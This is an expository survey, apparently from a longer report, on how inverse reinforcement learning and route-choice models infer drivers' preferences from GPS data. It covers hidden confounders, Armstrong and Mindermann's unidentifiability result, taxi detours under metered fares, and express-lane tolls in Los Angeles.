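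In a simplified example, the car in front slows down half the time. The human driver accelerates whenever it isn't slowing, and so always keeps a good distance. If the data don't show whether the car in front is slowing, a program trained to copy the driver's actions accelerates at random half the time, and so keeps a good distance only half the time.

IRL does no better in this example. Drivers kept a good distance whether or not they accelerated, so a program that takes the data at face value calculates that every way of driving works equally well. It may then always accelerate, which goes wrong half the time. The program had the right goal from the start, keeping a good distance, but its estimate of the consequences of accelerating was wrong because its data only included people accelerating when it was safe.

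The same thing happens with the queue. Drivers often avoid the left-turn route when there is a queue, so most trips on it take place without one, and the average trip takes 11.1 minutes. A navigation company could compare this with the 12 minutes on the other route and recommend the left-turn route to everyone. People who followed the advice without looking out for the queue would take 12 minutes on average and save no time.

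Bareinboim and colleagues give conditions under which copying is safe. The analyst draws a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In the example, arrows go from the queue to both the driver's choice and the travel time, so the choice and the travel time are connected through a common cause as well as through the effect of the choice itself. Copying works if the program takes account of recorded variables that block every connection through a common cause. In the example, a complete record of queues would be enough. An action can also be exempt from this requirement if the program's later actions cancel its effect on the result. If a program can use everything recorded before each action and no set of variables meets these conditions, copying does worse than the original driver in at least one possible world that fits the diagram.

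A stricter version for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) requires every variable in the set to be necessary. The analyst can then calculate from the existing data how a different way of driving would turn out.

A program that uses every recorded variable can do worse than one that chooses its variables from the diagram. In one group of 10,000 simulated environments, the first missed the expert's performance by 0.13% on average, and the second by 0.04%. An extra variable can hurt when it depends on two unrecorded causes, one that affects the choice and one that affects the result. Grouping the data by that variable makes the two causes look connected.

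These conditions show when a program can perform as well as the driver, which is an easier task than measuring what she values. They also depend on the diagram, which can't be drawn from GPS records alone. An analyst who suspects that queues matter can add them to the diagram and learn that the data are insufficient, but if the analyst never thinks of queues, the diagram will omit them and wrongly indicate that the data are sufficient.

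### How much would have to be missing?

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) calculate how much unrecorded information could justify behaviour that looks mistaken. Suppose doctors give one treatment to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and another to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, standard IRL suggests that the second treatment is better and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. But the doctors could equally be right every time and the records incomplete. The researchers assume this is the case and look for the smallest addition to the records that would make the doctors' choices optimal.

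The method has two steps. It first runs standard IRL to estimate one reward, *r*, that applies to everyone. It then keeps this reward fixed and allows each patient or trip *n* its own adjustments:

*r*ₙ(*x*, *a*) = *r*(*x*, *a*) + Σₖ *κ*(*x*, *μ*ₖ) *z*ₙₖ(*a*)

Here *x* is the recorded situation and *a* is the action. Each *μ*ₖ is a point among the possible situations, and *κ* is 1 there and falls towards zero further away. The adjustment *z*ₙₖ(*a*) therefore makes an action more or less attractive only in situations close to *μ*ₖ. A penalty keeps the adjustments small. Their total size, averaged over all trips, measures how much may be missing from the data.

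The researchers first tried this on simulated travellers who had to go left or right at a certain place, depending on something only the travellers knew. Standard IRL predicted 67.9% of their actions there, and adding adjustments with an average size of 1.2 raised this to 99.6%. In a version with two such places, the size was 1.1 when one hidden fact settled both decisions and 2.7 when each depended on its own hidden fact. The size of the adjustments therefore grew with the amount of hidden information, not with the number of decisions.

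They then removed information from two medical datasets, one from a simulator of cancer treatment and the other from real treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care.

| Data | Information kept | Actions matched by standard IRL | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer simulator | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer simulator | Time and two features | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
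| Cancer simulator | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In both cases, the adjustments grew as the researchers removed useful information. Removing weak predictors made almost no difference, as it should. The higher accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the program fits each patient's adjustments to the same actions it is then tested on.

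The sizes have no natural unit such as minutes, so they are useful mainly for comparing versions of the same data. Benac and colleagues also expect the method to work poorly when there are many recorded features. The method assumes that the decision-makers are nearly optimal and provides no way to check this. If a taxi driver takes a slow road because she has misremembered the map, the method counts her mistake as missing information.

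The two-step method has another drawback as a way to measure preferences. In the left-turn example, the first step would give each turn a weight of 0.5, as before, and the second step would leave that weight unchanged. The adjustments would push drivers towards the left-turn route on some days and away from it on others. The analyst would learn that something was missing, but the weight of a left turn would still include the average effect of the queue.

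A more direct way to check a single weight, long used in economics and statistics, is to work out how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn the estimate. For left turns, an average unrecorded delay of one minute per turn would be enough. The analyst could time left turns at a few junctions to see whether delays of that length are common.

Benac and colleagues mention a 2019 version by the economist Emily Oster, which is based on how much an estimate changes when the analyst adds the available variables. Suppose drivers seem willing to travel 60 seconds longer to avoid a left turn, but this estimate drops to 35 seconds when the analyst adds traffic reports, and the model fits the choices much better. Since the reports miss many queues, queues may also explain much of the remaining 35 seconds. If the estimate stays at 60, unreported queues could explain it only if they were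 linked to left turns much more closely than the reported ones.

### Instruments and control functions

Economists can sometimes correct an estimate without measuring the missing confounder if they find an instrument, a recorded variable that changes the feature of interest for reasons unrelated to that confounder. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) lists the three conditions an instrument must meet: it must be independent of the hidden influences, shift the feature, and affect the outcome only through that feature.

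Suppose the smooth road from the earlier example has a level crossing, where freight trains sometimes hold up traffic for 8 minutes. Drivers can see from the fork whether the barrier is down. When it is, many switch to the other road, which slows traffic there and reduces congestion on the smooth road.

| | Smooth road | Other road | Share on the smooth road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No train | 12 minutes | 10 minutes | 73% |
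| Train | 18 minutes | 12 minutes | 27% |

The train increases the smooth road's time disadvantage from 2 minutes to 6. The share of drivers who take that road falls from 73% to 27%, which means its overall advantage falls from 1 unit to −1. Dividing the 2-unit change by the 4 extra minutes gives the correct weight of 0.5 per minute. The road's smoothness cancels out because it is the same with and without a train.

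The comparison fails if trains run mostly during rush hour, when drivers may be in more of a hurry, or if drivers dislike level crossings for reasons other than the wait. Researchers can use the data to confirm that trains slow the road down, but they usually have to argue, rather than test, that neither of these problems arises.

With many roads and features, economists often use a control function, which applies the same idea in two steps. Suppose the city has many pairs of roads like this, and the roads with crossings are no smoother than the others on average. The analyst first predicts the difference in travel time from the trains alone, which gives zero without a train and 4 minutes with one. In both cases, the smooth road's disadvantage is 2 minutes more than predicted because it attracts extra traffic. These leftover minutes reveal the appeal that the map doesn't record.

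In the second step, the analyst adds the leftover minutes to the choice model as a feature. In the fitted model, each minute of travel time makes a road less attractive by 0.5, and each leftover minute makes it more attractive by 1. Without the second feature, these effects were combined, so each minute of delay appeared to make a road more attractive by 0.5. The correction depends on the same three conditions. It also assumes that the leftover minutes rise in step with the road's hidden appeal, which they may not do if one road has room for extra traffic and another is already full.

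An instrument for left turns is harder to find, because it would have to change the number of left turns on a route without changing the queues. Even a ban on left turns wouldn't qualify, though real interventions often help researchers, because it would also remove the cars waiting to turn.

Shao and colleagues use a person's own past as the instrument. They separate circumstances that the person sees but the data omit from disturbances that nobody sees at the time. In their example, airline staff know about seasonal demand when they set profit margins, but ticket prices also depend on operating costs that the staff don't yet know. If such a disturbance lasts only a few steps, what happened before it began is unrelated to it but still helps predict the present situation. The analyst needs to know how long disturbances last. The longer they last, the further back the analyst has to look for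 an instrument, and the less that instrument helps.

The method also assumes that the disturbance is added to the action, which makes sense for a price or a steering angle but not for a choice between two roads. It corrects only for disturbances that the expert doesn't see. When the expert does see something the data leave out, as a driver sees a queue, the method can only estimate what she would do on average, given what happened earlier in the trip.

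## Does a slower route show a preference, a mistake or an incentive?

Even an analyst who knew about every queue would find drivers taking slower routes than they could have. A driver may prefer the slower route, wrongly believe it is faster, or earn more by taking it. Standard models assume the first explanation. If drivers often choose a road for reasons the recorded features don't cover, its estimated reward goes up, whether they enjoy the road, misjudge it or profit from it.

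### How often do drivers take the fastest route?

The 35% figure that Ziebart and colleagues cite depends on a commercial route planner's travel times, which may have been wrong. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, measured travel times themselves. They put GPS devices in commuters' cars in Minneapolis–St. Paul for up to 13 weeks in 2008 and obtained 25,157 usable trips from 143 drivers. They estimated how long other routes would have taken from the same cars' speeds, averaged by time of day over several weeks. For roads with ten or fewer records, they used the average speed for that type of road.

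*Understanding individual routing behaviour* (Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2016) used 92,419 trips by 526 private cars in four European cities over 18 months. For trips that a driver made repeatedly between the same two places, the researchers compared the driver's most-used route with the suggestions of a popular online routing service, which takes typical traffic into account. The cars logged only one position a minute, so the researchers compared routes by the largest distance between them, not road by road. They counted two of a driver's trips as the same route if the trips stayed within about 500 metres of each other.

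| Trips | Source of travel times | What counts as a match | Share on the fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes cited by Ziebart and colleagues | Commercial route planner | Fastest according to the planner | 35% |
| Zhu and Levinson, all trips | Speeds of the cars in the study | Identical roads | 34% |
| | | At least 90% the same | 40% |
| Zhu and Levinson, commutes only | Speeds of the cars in the study | Identical roads | 13.5% |
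| | | At least 90% the same | 21.7% |
| Lima and colleagues, favourite routes | Online routing service | Small distance from the first suggestion | 47% |

Commutes matched less often because they were longer, and longer trips usually offer more alternatives. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, the share of drivers on the fastest route was lowest, at about 5%, when the endpoints were around 20 miles apart. Lima and colleagues also found that for 34% of repeated trips, none of the routes a driver used matched any of the service's suggestions (up to three).

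Most drivers lost little time, however. In Zhu and Levinson's data, about half of the trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90% took less than five minutes longer, in an area where the average commute took 24 minutes. In the earlier examples, where a minute has a weight of 0.5, 44% of drivers would choose a route that is 30 seconds slower than the only alternative. Drivers could therefore care about little besides time even if a low share of their trips exactly match the fastest route.

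Some of the apparent lost time may be estimation error, because the route that looks fastest tends to be one whose time the researchers underestimated. Suppose ten routes all take 20 minutes, and each estimate is typically a minute too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the lowest of the ten estimates will be about 18.5 minutes on average, so a driver who lost no time will seem to have lost about a minute and a half. The effect is smaller for real alternatives because they share many roads.

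Some of the longer detours were probably errands. Zhu and Levinson ended a trip when the driver switched off the engine or stopped for five minutes, so a parent who stopped for two minutes to drop off a child appears to have taken an indirect route to work. Lima and colleagues suspect that drivers who went far out of their way were giving somebody a lift.

### Signs of habit and error

A third of the repeated trips in Lima and colleagues' data followed a single route for the whole period. When drivers used several routes, they tended to settle on a favourite after making the trip more than 20 times. They may have tried the alternatives and kept the best, or they may have stopped looking. A disruption that makes people try new routes, such as a London Underground strike, can help show which happened.

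Drivers also misjudge travel times. Zhu and Levinson cite research that found systematic errors, and one of their own results is consistent with this. They tried to reproduce the commuters' routes by giving every road a random travel time, finding the fastest route and repeating this 48 times with new random times. When the times varied as much as real ones, they reproduced 33% of the routes, counting a route as reproduced if at least 80% of it matched. When the times varied more than they did on most real roads, they reproduced 44%. They suggest that the random times may represent drivers' imperfect knowledge of the network. But the random times could also represent differences in taste, since times that make highways slow produce the route of someone who dislikes highways.

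Other research connects detours with the way people plan. Lima and colleagues list landmarks, hills and the straightness of the first stretch among the influences that researchers have identified. On landmarks, they cite a large study of London minicabs by Manley, Addison and Cheng (2015), which compares shortest paths with routes planned around anchor points, the well-known places people navigate by. A driver who plans every trip across the river over one familiar bridge may never consider a faster one. A route choice model would assign the familiar bridge a high reward, although she may have no particular liking for it.

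Return trips can provide a clue. If she enjoys a boulevard, she should take it both to work and home, as long as traffic and one-way streets allow. If she picks the route that starts straightest, she may take the boulevard in the morning and a different road in the evening. But the difference suggests a planning habit only if we assume that nobody values a straight start for its own sake.

### Can behaviour alone separate a preference from a mistake?

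Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what happens without assumptions of this kind. They describe a person by two things, a reward and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and errors. If *R* is the reward, *p* the planner and *π* what the person would do in every possible situation, then a pair fits when

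*p*(*R*) = *π*

The analyst observes only the driver's behaviour, *π*, and has to infer both the planner, *p*, and the reward, *R*. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any reward, some planner would produce the observed behaviour. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour.

We can try this on a habitual detour. Every morning a driver takes a 12-minute road along the river, although another route takes 10 minutes. At least four descriptions of her fit:

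| Driver | What she values | How she chooses | What would help her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Saving time, but the river is worth three minutes | Takes the best route | Nothing, she is on it |
| Perverse | The opposite: she enjoys delay and hates the river | Takes the worst route | The 10-minute route |
| Rule-follower | Nothing | Always turns right at the bakery | Nothing, she doesn't care |
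| Mistaken | Saving time only | Takes what she thinks is fastest, but believes the other route takes 15 minutes | Telling her that it takes 10 |

A perverse driver, who always picks the route with the lower total reward, makes the same choice as a rational driver whose rewards have the opposite signs. If each minute has a reward of −1 and the river has a reward of 3, the river route totals −9 and the other route −10, so the rational driver takes the river route. Reversing the signs of the rewards changes the totals to 9 and 10, and the perverse driver also takes the river route because its total is lower.

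The maximum-entropy formula has the same symmetry. If we reverse the signs of all the weights and of *λ*, the spread of the random part, every probability stays the same. A 73% share on the faster of two routes therefore fits both drivers who want to save time and mostly succeed, and drivers who want to waste time and mostly fail. Estimation software never produces the second result because it treats *λ* as positive.

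Favouring simple descriptions does not rule out the odd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits the driver's behaviour is enough to reproduce it, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The odd pairs come close to this minimum. For the rule-follower, the program needs to specify only the behaviour and a reward of zero. For a rational driver, it can assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. The program for the perverse driver is the same as the rational driver's, with two minus signs added.

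A realistic description probably takes a longer program, because it would have to specify which of her routes are habits, how far she misjudges each road and whether she gets worse at this when she is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this part of their result but don't prove it. Their reasons include that people disagree about what counts as rational and that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences. The result also depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the realistic description is the shortest.

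More observation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a colleague mentions the 10-minute route and the driver switches to it the next day. The switch is consistent with her having been mistaken, which is what most people would conclude, but also with the rule "turn right at the bakery until someone mentions the other route", and with a rational driver who enjoyed the river only until that conversation. Since *π* covers what she would do in every situation, including this one, pairs of all these kinds still fit.

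This ambiguity is worse than the one caused by junction numbers because it can reverse the ranking of routes between two points, which junction numbers left unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to a machine that tries to help someone using only her behaviour as evidence. They show that, whatever the machine does, some reward that fits her behaviour would make its results fall short of the best possible by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

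People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and also suggest that knowing how a person reached a decision could help. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he will win. Seeing her calculation would show which she wanted, if we could tell which part of it referred to the cards and which to Bob. A GPS trace does not record a driver's reasoning, although researchers could ask her about it.

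### Models of drivers who make mistakes

Researchers usually assume that drivers are noisily rational, meaning that they make errors at random and make serious errors less often. This fits the many trips on which drivers lost only a few seconds, but not the mistaken driver, who makes the same error every morning. Once she has taken the river road on 200 mornings, a model that treats errors as random will assign a probability close to 1 that she likes the river.

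A model can instead include a particular kind of mistake. In two papers from 2015 that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman estimate people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead or giving too much weight to immediate drawbacks. A driver with the second bias might leave a highway to avoid a two-minute queue, even though the other road will later delay her by four minutes. A model that allows for this bias can account for her choice without assuming that she dislikes highways.

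Ignorance can be part of the model too. Suppose half of all drivers take a 12-minute route by the river instead of a 10-minute route. Perhaps they all know both routes and the view is worth two minutes to them. Or perhaps nobody cares about the view, and 32% of drivers have never heard of the faster route. Of the remaining 68%, the usual 27% take the slower route, which also makes half in total. On these trips the two explanations are indistinguishable, but they imply different responses if roadworks delay traffic along the river:

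| Extra time on the river route | Share who take it if they like the view | Share who take it if 32% don't know the other route |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 6 minutes | 12% | 35% |
| 12 minutes | Under 1% | 32% |

Drivers who don't know about the alternative cannot respond to the delay, so the share stops falling at 32%. The analyst could use this floor to estimate how many drivers are unaware. But parents with a school on the river road would produce a similar floor, and so would a few people who love the view far more than the rest. Long delays might also prompt unaware drivers to look at a map and find the alternative.

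Another approach is to learn what mistakes people make in tasks where their goal is known, then apply that knowledge to tasks where the goal is unknown. A later version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes an anonymous 2019 submission, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, which uses a flexible planning model that starts out noisily rational and then adapts to fit someone who makes systematic errors. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try.

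For drivers, the known task might be a courier's shift. If a courier who earns a fixed sum per parcel keeps avoiding a highway that would save three minutes, the analyst could infer that he overestimates how long the highway takes. The analyst could then correct for this error when studying the courier's private trips. This assumes that the courier wants only to finish early and that he misjudges the highway in the same way when he is off duty. The inference would be wrong if he avoids the highway because he hates highways, whether or not he is working.

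### When a longer route pays better

Taxi drivers sometimes work for a fixed fare, like the courier, and sometimes on a running meter. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi (2019) used this difference to separate mistakes from incentives in New York in *Do Digital Platforms Reduce Moral Hazard?* Moral hazard is the economists' term for the temptation to act against the interests of a customer who can't easily check. One of the three authors worked for Uber, which supplied part of the data.

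In 2016, a New York taxi ride cost $2.50 to start and $2.50 a mile in moving traffic. In the researchers' model, a driver lengthens the route until the extra fare no longer makes up for the risk of a penalty and the earnings lost by finishing later. If the next passenger would travel three miles, that trip would earn the driver $10 with the new starting charge, or $3.33 a mile. An extra mile with the current passenger earns only $2.50. The detour pays if the chance of finding the next passenger straight away is below 2.50/3.33, or 75%, before counting the risk of getting caught. In the middle of Manhattan, the chance is often high enough to make detours unprofitable. Between Manhattan and John F. Kennedy (JFK) Airport, taxis charged a flat $52, so a detour didn't raise the fare.

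To compare routes fairly, the researchers matched each taxi trip with an Uber trip that began and ended at the same street corners, on the same streets and in the same direction of traffic. At airports, both trips had to use the same terminal. They also had to start within 15 minutes of each other, so both drivers faced much the same queues and closures. The researchers therefore didn't need a record of those conditions. This gave them 90,431 pairs from the first half of 2016.

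| Type of trip | Taxi's fare | Average taxi distance, compared with the matched Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Within central Manhattan | Metered | 2% shorter |
| Between Manhattan and JFK | Flat | 1% shorter |
| Other airport trips, mostly LaGuardia | Metered | 6% longer |

Liu and colleagues use Manhattan trips as the benchmark because drivers there had little to gain from a detour. Taxis drove 8% farther on metered airport trips, relative to that benchmark. Brynjolfsson, Dowlatabadi and Liu (2021) also report 8% in their summary of the version published in *Management Science*. In the working paper (Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi 2018), which used a slightly different sample, the figure was 7.4%.

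Taxi drivers might have taken longer routes by mistake, since they mostly did not follow GPS navigation and Uber drivers generally did. But poor navigation should also have lengthened taxi routes on the unmetered trips to and from JFK, which also crossed the river and averaged almost 19 miles, compared with 10 for the metered airport trips. The 2018 working paper adds that taxis leaving LaGuardia took longer routes to Manhattan, which their drivers knew well, than to the outer boroughs.

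The researchers also looked at three routes between Midtown Manhattan and LaGuardia. The shortest uses a toll-free bridge, another goes through the Midtown Tunnel, and the longest follows a highway along the East River. The tunnel and the longest route have the same toll. Compared with taxis that left at about the same time and took the bridge, those in the tunnel needed 10% less time and those on the longest route needed 6% less. An analyst who compared the longest route only with the bridge would miss that the tunnel was faster and conclude that drivers went out of their way to save time. Taxi drivers used the longest route more often than Uber drivers at every hour of the day, and those who had made the trip most often were the most likely to choose a longer route and arrive later.

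Ignorance is unlikely to explain a detour that becomes more common with experience. A preference could still explain it if experienced drivers find the highway easier or its traffic more predictable. The lack of detours on flat-fare trips is evidence against a preference, but it isn't conclusive because drivers going to JFK have different routes to choose from. The ideal test would compare drivers' choices on the same roads with and without a meter.

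Liu and colleagues followed 1,999 people who drove taxis in 2013 and worked for Uber in 2016. As taxi drivers, these switchers took longer routes than Uber drivers on metered airport trips. By 2016, the remaining taxi drivers were driving 5.4% farther than the switchers on such trips, again relative to Manhattan. The switchers' tastes in roads had presumably not changed much, but they now had GPS navigation as well as Uber's rules. The researchers could not check whether drivers who stayed with taxis had also changed, because the 2016 data did not identify taxi drivers.

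Drivers also added more distance when passengers were less likely to know the area. The extra distance on metered airport trips was 7.0% with local passengers and 8.9% with visitors. The taxi data didn't record where passengers lived, so Liu and colleagues used the home of the passenger in the matched Uber. Two people who travel from the same hotel to the same terminal are often both visitors, but not always, so this method may have misclassified some taxi passengers and understated the difference.

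Uber drivers respond to money too. Uber multiplies its fares when demand is high, which is known as surge pricing. During surges, the gap between taxis and Uber on metered airport trips narrowed by 1.6 percentage points, as one would expect if Uber drivers were taking longer routes. On trips to and from JFK, the change was about half as large and disappeared when the researchers compared only trips by the same driver. The 2019 manuscript plays down the effect as small, but the 2018 working paper and the 2021 summary present it as evidence that Uber drivers make detours when the fare is high enough.

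The detours added only about half a minute to an average metered airport trip of 33 minutes. A model of such trips would therefore predict travel times well but could give a badly wrong estimate of how drivers feel about distance.

### Separating the fare from the road

In moving traffic, the fare on a metered trip is $2.50 plus $2.50 per mile, so fare and distance always rise together. A model that includes the fare as a feature can therefore estimate only the combined effect of the two, as with speed and width in the city where fast roads were always wide.

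Flat-fare trips can help separate a preference from an incentive. Suppose two routes take equally long, but one is a mile longer. If 27% of taxi drivers take the longer route on flat-fare trips, a logit model implies that the extra mile lowers its utility by about 1 unit. If drivers split evenly on metered trips, where the longer route earns an extra $2.50 in fare, the money makes up for the mile, so a dollar is worth about 0.4 units. An analyst who had only the metered trips would conclude that drivers don't mind distance, and might recommend the longer route to private motorists, who would pay for the petrol and receive no fare.

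This calculation assumes that drivers would take the same routes on both kinds of trips if the fares were the same. It also treats the risk of a complaint as constant, although a driver may be bolder with a passenger who is looking at a phone.

*What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in Athens that varied what drivers believed about their passengers. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the best route. They were about 15 percentage points more likely to manipulate the bill when passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs. Whether a passenger seemed rich made no apparent difference, although a 2011 working-paper version had reported that higher income seemed to lead to more fraud.

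A detour appears in the GPS trace, where it may look like a preference for longer routes, but a driver can also overcharge a passenger on a direct route. In *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter had some taxi passengers mention that their employer would pay, and found that these passengers were about 13% more likely to pay too much. An analyst can't measure this response from routes alone, and an absence of detours doesn't prove that drivers charged fairly.

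### Choices that passengers and apps make

Taxi passengers often pay for the driver's choice of route. In New York, they pay tolls on top of the fare. A driver who takes the Midtown Tunnel for $5.54 and saves three minutes appears to value an hour at about $111, but is spending the passenger's money. Zhu and Levinson describe a study of 1,500 taxis in Nagoya, Japan, in which drivers often took a toll road to the airport even when it was slower than the free alternatives. The study's researchers thought the drivers either didn't know the network well enough or wanted a more predictable trip. Drivers also have less reason to avoid a toll when the passenger pays it.

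The passenger may choose the route. If one passenger in five asks for the highway, and drivers otherwise split evenly between a highway and a street that take the same time, 60% of trips will take the highway. The model will infer that drivers would accept about 50 extra seconds to use the highway. That estimate might be useful to a company that plans routes for passengers, but it misstates the drivers' preferences.

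A navigation app can have a larger effect because it makes a suggestion on every trip. Suppose drivers don't mind left turns, but their app avoids them where possible. It recommends a 12-minute route with no left turns over a 10-minute route with two. Half of the drivers follow the app without comparing routes. The others choose for themselves, and 27% of them take the 12-minute route, so 63% of all drivers take it. With a weight of 0.5 per minute, the model estimates a left turn to be as bad as about a minute and a half of driving. This estimate mixes the drivers' preferences with the app's settings.

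An app that recommends the fastest route causes the opposite problem. If half of the drivers accept its suggestion of the 10-minute route and 73% of the others choose the same route, 87% of drivers take it. The estimated weight of a minute rises from 0.5 to 0.93, so drivers seem to value time almost twice as much as they do. Comparing drivers' routes with the fastest route also becomes circular if an online service supplies that route, because drivers who use the service will match its first suggestion more often.

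Drivers may have good reasons to follow an app even when they know a better route. Uber passengers can see the recommended route on a screen, and most of them rate the driver afterwards. In New York, Uber began to consider removing drivers when their average rating fell below 4.5 out of 5. Liu and colleagues found that, among Uber trips that were shorter than the matched taxi trips, the shorter the Uber trip was, the less likely the driver was to get a high rating. They suspect that passengers can't tell a shortcut from a trick and mark drivers down for leaving the suggested route. A driver who stays on it may therefore be protecting her rating.

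An analyst with a record of the app's suggestions could add "the app recommended this route" as a feature. Its weight would combine several motives, including trust in the app's traffic data, the wish to avoid thinking about the route, and worry about ratings. It would also include some of the effect of real queues, since a good app recommends a different road when the usual one is blocked. A driver who sees the queue and avoids it without checking the app will appear to be following the app's recommendation.

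## What do tolls, closures and experiments add to GPS traces?

A queue, an app's suggestion and a driver's own taste can all lead her to choose the same road at the same time, so researchers often can't separate their effects using ordinary GPS traces. Separating them is easier when the price or length of a route changes for reasons unrelated to the driver or the day's traffic. Drivers who face the change are then similar, on average, to those who don't, so any difference in their routes is a response to the change. The freight trains at the level crossing in an earlier example caused this kind of change. Researchers can also set prices at random, or study what drivers do when a strike or an accident closes a route.

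### A toll set by coin flip

Suppose a toll road is 4 minutes faster than the free road and has a smoother surface, which the map doesn't record. Drivers value their time at $30 an hour and the smoother surface at $1 a trip. As each driver approaches, a computer picks her toll at random and displays it. On randomly chosen trips, it also announces that a signal will hold her at the entrance for 2 minutes. If a minute has a weight of 0.5, a dollar has a weight of 1.

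| Toll | Time saved | Share on the toll road |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 4 minutes | 73% |
| $4 | 4 minutes | 27% |
| $2 | 2 minutes | 50% |

Two extra dollars lower the toll road's advantage from 1 unit to −1, so each dollar has a weight of 1. Two extra minutes lower it from 1 to 0, so each minute has a weight of 0.5. Time is therefore worth 50 cents a minute, or $30 an hour. The surface cancels out, as it did at the level crossing. Drivers who are late for a flight are as likely to get the $4 toll as the $2 toll, so the analyst doesn't need to know who is in a hurry.

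Varying only the toll would not be enough to isolate the value drivers place on time. The analyst could work out that drivers would split evenly between the routes at a toll of $3, but paying $3 to save 4 minutes works out to $45 an hour, and that figure includes what drivers pay for the smooth surface.

The computer also has to set each driver's toll separately. If it raised the toll for everyone, fewer drivers would take the toll road, and the time saved would change too. And it has to tell drivers about the hold at the entrance. Otherwise they would choose as before, and the analyst would conclude that they don't care about time.

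### Paying to be on time in Los Angeles

Tolls on real express lanes often follow the traffic. Mattia (2023), in *The Distribution of Value of Time*, uses data from lanes where the toll is a continuous function of traffic density. On the I-10 freeway in Los Angeles, a computer adjusts the toll for each of five segments every five minutes:

new toll = old toll + *κ* × (change in cars per mile)

Here *κ* is always positive and increases as the lane fills. When the free lanes slow down, more drivers enter the express lanes and the toll rises.

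This can make high tolls look attractive. In the example above, 73% of drivers pay $2 to save 4 minutes. If a traffic jam on the free road increases the saving to 10 minutes and the toll to $4, 88% pay. An analyst who recorded the tolls but not the jam would conclude that drivers prefer higher tolls. Recording the jam helps, but drivers may also take a high toll as a sign of delays ahead, in which case they are reacting partly to the delay they expect and not only to the price.

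*The Value of Urgency* (Bento, Roth and Waxman, 2020) studies 433,623 weekday morning trips in the I-10 express lanes in 2013. Drivers paid an average toll of $3.73 and saved an average of 4.3 minutes compared with the free lanes, which comes to $52 an hour. The average wage in their neighbourhoods was about $20 an hour. For the 10% of trips that saved the least time, the same calculation gives about $320 an hour. Yet the most common cars in the lanes were Honda Civics, Toyota Corollas and Toyota Camrys, and the drivers who made those trips used the lanes only about nine times a month.

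The researchers explain this by separating the value of saving a minute from the value of arriving on time. If a shift starts at 8:00, arriving at 8:01 may be almost as bad as arriving at 8:10. They call the fixed amount that a driver would pay to avoid being late the value of urgency, and estimate it with the equation

toll = urgency + (value of time × time saved) + (value of reliability × reduction in delay risk)

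They measured delay risk as the gap between the median travel time and the 80th percentile, and fitted the equation separately for each of the 9,054 accounts with at least five trips. On average, urgency was worth $3.24 a trip, time $8.19 an hour and reliability $17.61 an hour. The researchers attribute 87% of what drivers were willing to pay to urgency, though by another calculation in the paper its share is 77% to 81%.

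Leaving reliability aside, these estimates imply that a driver pays $3.51 to save 2 minutes and $4.61 to save 10. The first price is equivalent to $105 an hour and the second to $28, even though the driver's preferences are the same. If the lanes saved twice as much time as they do now, an analyst who assumed $52 an hour would forecast that drivers would pay about $7.50, while the urgency estimates imply about $4.30.

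The timing of trips supports the explanation. Use of the lanes rose 10 to 15 minutes before common starting times such as 8:00 and fell right after. But the fixed amount could also reflect comfort, or a belief that the lanes are safer. Bento and colleagues therefore compared weekday mornings with weekends, when the lanes should be just as comfortable but fewer drivers have to be somewhere on time. The fixed amount was $2.44 higher on weekday mornings.

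Drivers may also have overestimated the time they would save. The researchers calculate that drivers would have to be wrong by 24 minutes on every trip to explain the whole value of urgency, but this assumes that they value time at only $8.19 an hour. Drivers might instead value time at $27 an hour and expect to save 7 minutes on any trip, plus 18 seconds for every minute they really save. They would then overestimate the saving by only about 4 minutes on average, but the equation would give almost the same results, with a fixed amount of $3.15 and a value of time of $8.10 an hour.

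Better evidence against this explanation comes from October 2013, when new signs at the entrances began to show how much time drivers would save. If the fixed amount came from exaggerated expectations, it should have fallen, but it was $3.62 after the signs went up.

A harder problem is that a computer set the tolls. A driver who pays $4 shows only that the trip was worth at least that much to her. The researchers infer the value of a minute from how many segments she buys, since each additional segment adds to both the toll and the time saved. But a driver who stays in the lane until it ends has no more segments to turn down, so she may value a minute at much more than the estimate. Some of the $3.24 could therefore be an ordinary value of time.

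The data also include only drivers who used the lanes, and rising tolls screen out those who would pay less. Bento and colleagues caution against applying their estimates to other drivers on the same freeway, who may be late less often. They mention a congestion-pricing experiment in Bangalore by the economist Kreindler, in which the estimated costs of arriving early or late were fairly low.

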